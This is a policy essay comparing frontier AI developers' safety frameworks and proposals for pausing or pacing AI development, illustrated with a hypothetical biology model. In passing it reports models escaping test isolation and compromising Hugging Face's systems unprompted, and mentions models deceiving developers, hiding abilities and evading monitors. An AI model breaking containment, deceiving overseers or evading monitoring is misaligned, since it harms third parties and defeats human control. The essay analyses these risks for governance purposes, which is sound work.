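The argument for these rules starts from the fact that a model's danger depends on who can use it and how. OpenAI writes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". Larch poses far less risk if a vaccine laboratory uses it through OpenAI's servers, with its staff identified and its requests logged, than if anyone can download it. When Meta tests mitigations for a model on its own servers, it considers attackers who can only send prompts. For a downloadable model, it also considers attackers who can retrain it. If work has to stop as soon as a capability appears, regardless of how the model would be released, the vaccine research is lost even though a narrower release might have prevented the misuse.

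Restricting who can use a model works well against misuse by outsiders and less well against a model that might act on its own. Meta expects loss-of-control risks to be about as likely "with any type of deployment, including internal deployment". According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Restricting customer access would not have prevented this, because the models were being tested internally.

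A developer can answer that mitigations can begin before release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required stronger isolation for code that its models write and extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate layers of protection for research, internal use and external release. Covering development is a better answer than a promise about release alone, but OpenAI strengthened its isolation and monitoring after a containment failure, and it paused some training for two weeks while it hardened its systems. A mitigation rule that covers development will sometimes also require a halt.

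Withholding a model can also leave people less safe. In cybersecurity, a model that can find software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. OpenAI argues that there is now a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before attackers have the same tools. If OpenAI keeps a model to itself for six months, hospitals and software companies lose six months in which they could have used it to find and repair flaws. When another developer releases a similar model, attackers can use it to find the flaws that remain.

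The strength of this argument depends on how soon attackers would get the capability elsewhere and how quickly defenders would use their head start. OpenAI concedes that many organisations have weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, so finding a flaw does not mean anyone will fix it. The argument is also stronger for giving the model to defenders first than for selling it to everybody. Similarly, if a model has dangerous cyber abilities, Meta plans to study whether attackers or defenders gain more and to consider special access for major software providers and widely used open-source projects. The case is even weaker in biology, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that fast.

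Developers also say they learn from how people use their models. Real users try things that testers did not think of, and a company that watches for abuse can see which tricks work and block them. A developer that waits for perfect mitigations before releasing its model may never find out where those mitigations are weak. OpenAI counts the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) as evidence about its safeguards, and suggests releasing a model to successively wider groups. Meta sometimes tries a new model on a small percentage of users first.

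Learning from failures during deployment is harder to rely on for catastrophes. OpenAI's framework tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which rules out learning from the first disaster. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Developers can learn from smaller failures, such as a blocked attempt or a jailbreak that gets a forbidden but harmless answer. This evidence is useful as long as serious attackers behave roughly like the people a company has already caught. A patient attacker who tests a method privately and uses it once would leave little to learn from.

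### A cheaper response can start earlier

Perhaps the best argument for mitigation rules is that companies may act on them while the evidence is still uncertain. A company will want strong evidence before it halts a model worth billions, but it may add a filter because of a worrying test result. Developers already do this. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally finding that it has. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm, with proportionate responses. Meta provisionally rates a model as high, and so holds back deployment, once the model passes a set of fairly simple hacking tests. It lifts the rating only if harder tests justify it.

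A cheaper response can be worth using against a less likely disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that Larch might cause $200 billion of damage. A halt would cost $2 billion and remove the whole risk, while mitigations would cost $100 million and remove 80 per cent of it. For a company that weighed only these sums, mitigations would be better than doing nothing if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 1,600, but a halt would be better than doing nothing only if the chance were above 1 in 100. If the chance fell between those two figures, a company whose only option was to halt would do nothing, even though mitigations would remove most of the risk.

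On the same numbers, the developer should stop once the chance of disaster passes about 1 in 21, because the 20 per cent of risk that the mitigations leave behind then outweighs the extra $1.9 billion that a halt would cost. The cut-off would be about 1 in 53 if the mitigations removed only half the risk, and close to certainty if they removed 99 per cent.

Mitigations can also be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, so a company under pressure to cut costs would have a reason to monitor less. But this expense is still much easier to accept than an indefinite halt, and the company can afford it for every model, including those that turn out to be harmless.

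### When the company judges its own safeguards

The calculation depends almost entirely on how much of the risk the mitigations remove, and the company that wants to release the model usually makes that estimate. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its advice. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level and also decide whether it is ready for release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an essay by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the company's earlier thresholds and stronger security, but points out that the company does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

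Stop rules have the same weakness, because the developer decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether it has met the exit condition. But the weakness is worse under a mitigation rule, because every release of a dangerous model depends on staff judging its safeguards adequate when the pressure to release is greatest.

Outsiders can try to get past a released model's refusals, but they cannot see how many harmful requests the developer's monitors miss or whether its staff respond in time. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for independent testing of safeguards only when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and good testers are available.

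OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, went further. It announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations that study AI models, would independently evaluate OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Access like this could supply much of the missing evidence about monitoring. Under the 2025 framework, though, OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model, so a critical assessment could affect that decision only by persuading them or the board, or by embarrassing the company in public.

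Outside checks matter more as models become more dangerous. OpenAI's ordinary mitigation rule applied to High models, but in September 2026 its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time and called for stronger safeguards for its release.

### Weights that anyone can download

Most of these arguments assume that the developer keeps control of the model. After publishing the weights, the developer can no longer screen requests, monitor use or ban an abusive customer, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI lists leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data as a possible safeguard. A developer could try this, but it would have to show that a capable attacker could not put the knowledge back.

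The argument about learning from use mostly fails for models with published weights, because the developer might learn of a problem but could not repair the copies already in circulation. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models after release. A company that discovers a new danger can quickly add a filter or withdraw the model if it runs on the company's own servers, but if the weights are published, the company can only warn people.

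Meta and Google DeepMind both allow for open release. If Meta is considering an open release, it trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get from it. As with any other release of a high model, the mitigations then have to bring the risk down to moderate, even against people who can retrain the model. For a model with Larch's abilities, that would probably amount to a ban on publishing the weights until someone invents much more durable safeguards. Google DeepMind's condition is looser. The company can treat its security as adequate if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", though it still has to bring the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before an external release.

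Meta points out that outsiders can inspect an open model, which partly answers the complaint that companies judge their own work. Researchers can study it without asking permission, and defenders can run it on networks they would never connect to another company's servers. But a developer can get some of these benefits by first giving vetted researchers and defenders access to a closed model. If nothing goes wrong, it can still publish the weights a year later, but it cannot recall them once they are published.

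## The case for making a stop depend on what rivals do

The rules described so far mostly govern how a developer treats its own model, whatever other companies are doing. Anthropic now thinks this is a mistake for the most demanding precautions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended the company's promise to pause on its own. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers' models together. If one developer paused to build protections while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

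### How an exception became the default

The idea goes back to the first scaling policies. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, quotes METR's original proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). METR suggested that a developer could include an escape clause allowing it to continue if it believed other companies' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

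Williams and Freund show that Anthropic widened its escape clause over time. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a "clearly bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0 it no longer needs an exception, because it starts from a lower level of protection and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too.

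Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy's upper levels to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger this requirement within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The promise to pause was about to become very hard to keep, which explains why Anthropic reconsidered it then and why critics distrust the reasons it gave.

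### What Anthropic promises alone

Version 3.0 has two lists of mitigations for each capability threshold. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever its rivals do, and recommends the second for the whole industry.

| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its present classifiers, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
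| Helping expert teams make new weapons worse than any past catastrophe | Apply those protections to more uses, and advise governments on the most worrying paths | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |
| Opportunities for a widely used model to commit sabotage | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
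| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models' alignment and publish reports | A strong argument that no user, state or insider gains much power to cause a catastrophe, and that models have no dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. For automated AI research, it says it cannot guarantee the safety of models that advanced. If Anthropic had trained Larch, it would have to keep its classifiers on the model even if a rival sold a similar model with none. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any protection it already had, but they find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it makes regardless of what rivals do.

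### When Anthropic still has to delay

One of Anthropic's remaining duties to delay, listed in Appendix A, applies when it has a clear lead. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and deployment as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

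Anthropic must also delay if its precautions have fallen behind those of careful rivals. This rule applies only when there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions. If a single rival adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

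Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation the rewrite was meant to address. Neither applies when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, and it admits it often won't have enough information. Both duties also depend on the term "highly capable", which for now refers only to AI research. Larch would not trigger a delay under Appendix A, however much it knew about pathogens, unless it also crossed the AI research threshold.

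In February the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. One is that the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough. The threshold also isn't met if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

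Anthropic made smaller changes in the versions in between. In April it added what it called a clarification, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Later that month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new weapons. A model previously met it by significantly helping well-funded teams, but now has to substitute for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

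By then Anthropic had said that it met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold itself, though the company was not certain. Since Appendix A includes models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", the first half of its condition may now be true. Whether Anthropic has a duty to delay would then depend on what it knows about its competitors.

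### Reports and goals in place of a pause

The prospect of a pause was meant to speed up Anthropic's safety work, and the company now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap to do this. It hopes that Risk Reports will help persuade governments to act, which it once hoped would happen when a model crossed a capability threshold.

The roadmap is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says that the goals are not "hard commitments", but that it will publish its progress and try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. Karnofsky expects this to work because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it has publicly linked to safety. His example is Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which needed help from many teams with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have built defences this strong without something like its scaling policy. However, that happened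 under the old policy, when missing the standard could have delayed a model, whereas missing a roadmap goal does not delay anything.

The early results are fairly good. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It met the goal in October 2026, ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" when it set the goal, so the target doesn't seem to have been trivial, though the company also judged its own success.

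Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models on sale and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It must estimate the risk left after mitigations, say whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and continues partly because rivals would pose a danger anyway, it must also compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

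These reports can be detailed. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic then lists reasons it might be wrong, such as that models may hide their abilities better, or notice tests more often, than it believes.

Williams and Freund value the reports but doubt they can replace a pause as a warning. If Anthropic wrote that the risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway, they argue, the public would react less than it would to a halt. This seems right, because a company that gives up revenue shows it believes its own warning. Anthropic also decides what to redact, and it has to get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

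### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a marginal-risk clause, which lets the company relax its own requirements if a careless rival has already released a comparably dangerous model. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, and relaxing its safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause, which it would have had to announce.

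If OpenAI cannot find out what a rival has done, its strict safeguards stay in force, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay in the same situation. OpenAI's last condition also limits how far two companies can weaken their safeguards in response to each other. Once OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards to just above a rival's, a rival with the same rule could not use that change as a reason to go lower. But a single reckless company could still lead every other developer to relax its safeguards to just above that company's level.

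The reasoning behind such clauses is strongest for misuse. Suppose a rival sells a model that is as capable as Larch in work on pathogens but has no filters. An attacker blocked by Larch's filters can use the rival's model instead, so the filters prevent little harm. But if five companies sold such models, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, even though withdrawing all five would remove the danger.

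The reasoning is much weaker for models that might act on their own. If two models each have a 1 in 100 chance of escaping control, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 in 100. The second developer adds about as much danger as the first, however reckless the first was. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore rule out most relaxations for such models. Anthropic makes no such distinction in Appendix A, although its AI research threshold there largely concerns such risks.

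### Would rivals carry on?

The argument against halting alone depends on three premises:

1. If a careful developer halts, its rivals will continue with weaker protections.
2. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk by more than its own models, and the pressure they put on rivals, raise it.
3. The developer can judge both of these things, including whether it really is the careful one.

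Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, relied on the first premise when he said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Kaplan and many others on both sides of the dispute.

Rivals have since shown more interest in slowing down than this suggests. After the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition for pacing. But OpenAI paused after the breach in response to its own accident, which doesn't show that it would slow down because Anthropic had. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's view that no single lab should decide the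 pace of AI alone.

The first premise also matters less for a short delay than for a halt lasting years. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in November Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, puts the delay at six weeks and adds that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. So Anthropic believes that slowing down alone for some weeks can be worthwhile. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But this is little evidence about a halt of a year or more, during which Anthropic could lose its place among the leaders.

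Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause might be the best way to sound the alarm. But he opposes promising one in advance because he expects a long period in which a developer cannot show whether its models are safe or dangerous. He thinks a company that paused then would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

### Does a careful developer at the frontier help?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) explains how Anthropic is supposed to make other companies safer. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that rivals can copy Anthropic's published safety research, and that its risk analyses improve public oversight.

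There is some evidence for this influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic says that the ideas behind such policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But this happened while Anthropic was promising to pause. Its influence could now lead other companies to weaken their own promises, and Williams and Freund worry that they will use the rewrite as an excuse to do so. Meta dropped its "stop development" label six weeks after the rewrite, though there is no evidence that Anthropic's change was the cause.

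Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". A more capable Anthropic model gives every company a reason to hurry, even though the safety methods Anthropic publishes might make all their models safer. He believes the company's record supports the strategy overall, but nobody can observe what the industry would have looked like without Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

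The second premise is more plausible for safety research that needs the newest models, such as testing whether they deceive their developers. Even then, a company that stopped training could keep studying its latest model for some time before the model became outdated. The premise therefore gives Anthropic a reason to avoid falling far behind, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should never stop first.

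### Every developer can think it is the careful one

To apply Appendix A properly, Anthropic would have to know what its competitors are training and how well they protect it, but companies mostly keep both secret. It would also have to compare itself with them fairly, despite having a lot to gain from continuing. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that the long debate over the change had ignored the financial interests of Anthropic's leaders.

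Suppose two companies each sincerely believe they are the careful one. Each continues because the other does, and each can point to the other as proof that it was right. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a company that has decided "the race is better with you in it" can never decide not to race. Mowshowitz expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead whenever a company would lose a lot by stopping.

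Anthropic would still have to delay if it had a clear lead, so its duties are less empty than this suggests. The harder problem is that Anthropic doesn't say what evidence would convince it that its presence at the frontier had stopped helping. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky has said that he wrote down when he would favour pausing alone. Publishing a list like that would make it easier to test whether Anthropic's presence still helps. Outside assessors who worked inside several companies could also compare the companies' precautions better than any of the companies can.

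### The broken promise

Many critics accept the new reasoning but object to how Anthropic treated the old promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable because people had relied on the promise. Another critic wrote that some people had made career decisions based on it.

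Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that a completely new kind of framework would inevitably change dramatically. He admits that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Evan Hubinger, who told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", now says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. His colleague Drake Thomas calls the new policy a substantial improvement, but says that he and other employees showed poor judgement in presenting the old commitments as more ironclad than they were.

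This last reply seems the most honest. The old escape clause does not fully excuse the change, because Anthropic rewrote the rule while saying that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, but came to a more favourable view by comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But their comparison leaves out some intermediate options, such as a promise to pause for a fixed number of weeks while outsiders examined the model.

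Mowshowitz has said that he will admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The delay in November is a partial test. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but it is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought the old promise might require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented these actions as voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants, so they do not commit Anthropic's leaders to doing the same again.

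## The case for stopping only by shared agreement or law

Anthropic's leaders, OpenAI's leaders and many of their employees now argue that a serious slowdown should bind every leading developer at once. A developer that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping and removes only its own share of the danger, but if all of them stop together, none loses its place to another. Several such proposals appeared in the second half of 2026. They differ a lot in what would trigger a stop, who would enforce it and how it would end, and some don't specify all three.

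### Asking for a brake

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the list had passed 1,200 names by the next day and included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

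The signatories want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace" AI development as it becomes automated. They do not ask any company to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they think no company or country can slow development alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, with a third party to support it.

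Mowshowitz thinks this distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down helped the statement win so many signatures (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The distinction also limits what the signatures prove, because someone who expects never to need to slow down can still agree that it would be good to be able to. Nor does the statement commit any company to slowing down.

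Anthropic had gone a little further in June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest competitors verifiably did so too. Anthropic wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on each other. It added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

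In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies' employees had asked the government for help with a slowdown five weeks earlier, in July, but the lawmakers wanted the companies to arrange one themselves.

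### OpenAI's movable limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that every lab would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes. Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold (both principles quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

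Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible start because many other mitigations depend on monitoring. If Larch, the imaginary biology model, could hide its actions from the staff and software monitoring it, its developer could no longer rely on them to catch misuse or an attempted escape.

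To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a text the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) before seeing it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens).

If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity would be 8. A better model that gave each one a probability of 1 in 4 would have a perplexity of 4. Because better models have lower perplexity, a shared limit would set a minimum perplexity that no lab's model could go below without proof of its safeguards.

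Developers can measure perplexity easily and repeatedly during training, so a company could notice that a model was approaching a limit, which is much harder with a months-long laboratory study. But to compare companies, someone would have to test all their models on the same unseen text and correct for the different ways they split words into tokens. OpenAI's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) are for its own code, which its rivals don't have. Perplexity is also a poor measure of particular dangers. Two models with the same score could differ in how well they answer questions about pathogens, and later training or better tools can make a model more dangerous without making it better at predicting text. A developer could use a perplexity limit to decide when to run the tests for dangerous abilities, but the limit could hardly replace them.

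Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes, who writes about education technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the first principle as it stands, because a limit that has no number and can move whenever safety improves does not yet rule anything out. It is less fair to the second, which is a mitigation rule much like the ones OpenAI already has, except that every lab would have to follow it. Such a rule could be very effective if someone other than the developer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

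OpenAI had been moving towards shared rules for some months. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for linked national and international standards, common measurements and common ways to report incidents. It also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI is therefore asking for shared limits while building the kind of system most likely to reach them, and the argument for shared rules gives it no reason to stop in the meantime. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they do not describe a test for whether they are about to surrender that control.

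### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei published his own plan on the same day. It builds on his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

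Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

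In the November essay, Amodei outlines a law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed auditors would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
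- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- At set capability thresholds, the law would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

The last of these is close to the stop rule that Anthropic gave up in February, except that a government would back it and it would bind every frontier company. The waiting period is the newest idea and differs from every rule in the companies' frameworks. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster and faster. The stop would begin when a company finished training the new model and end on a fixed date, whatever the company had learned by then. The rule is easy to check because nobody would have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. But a company could learn nothing during the waiting period and still carry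 on afterward.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it. During the wait, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. OpenAI's 2023 limit on development had a similar exemption.

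Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing down to 85, when the driver ought to stop. To show how little 14 days would achieve, he supposes that Anthropic trains six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei says he wants. Even that is an upper bound, because a company could continue its capability research with the previous model while the new one waited.

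Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a promise to stop even if others don't, but it is much vaguer than the one Anthropic dropped, because nobody outside the company can tell what would change its mind.

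Critics also ask why AI companies should design the limits at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning it. A rule that slows everyone equally would help the leader keep its lead. But Amodei's plan includes provisions that a company seeking only protection from competitors would be unlikely to request. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits.

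### Prohibiting superintelligence

Other campaigners want a shared stop to begin now. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

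The letter is too short to explain how such a ban would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants a halt, tried to work out the details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods let developers train more capable models with the same computing power.

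| Proposal | What would trigger a stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two principles | Reaching a shared capability threshold, with no number set | Not stated | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
| Amodei's waiting period | Training a significantly more capable frontier model | The government, under a new law | 60 to 90 days pass |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Reaching a threshold without matching gains in safety and security | The government, under a new law | Safety and security catch up |
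| The Future of Life Institute's prohibition | Any development of superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty | Training above a computing limit, or banned research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Development can go ahead without catastrophic risks |

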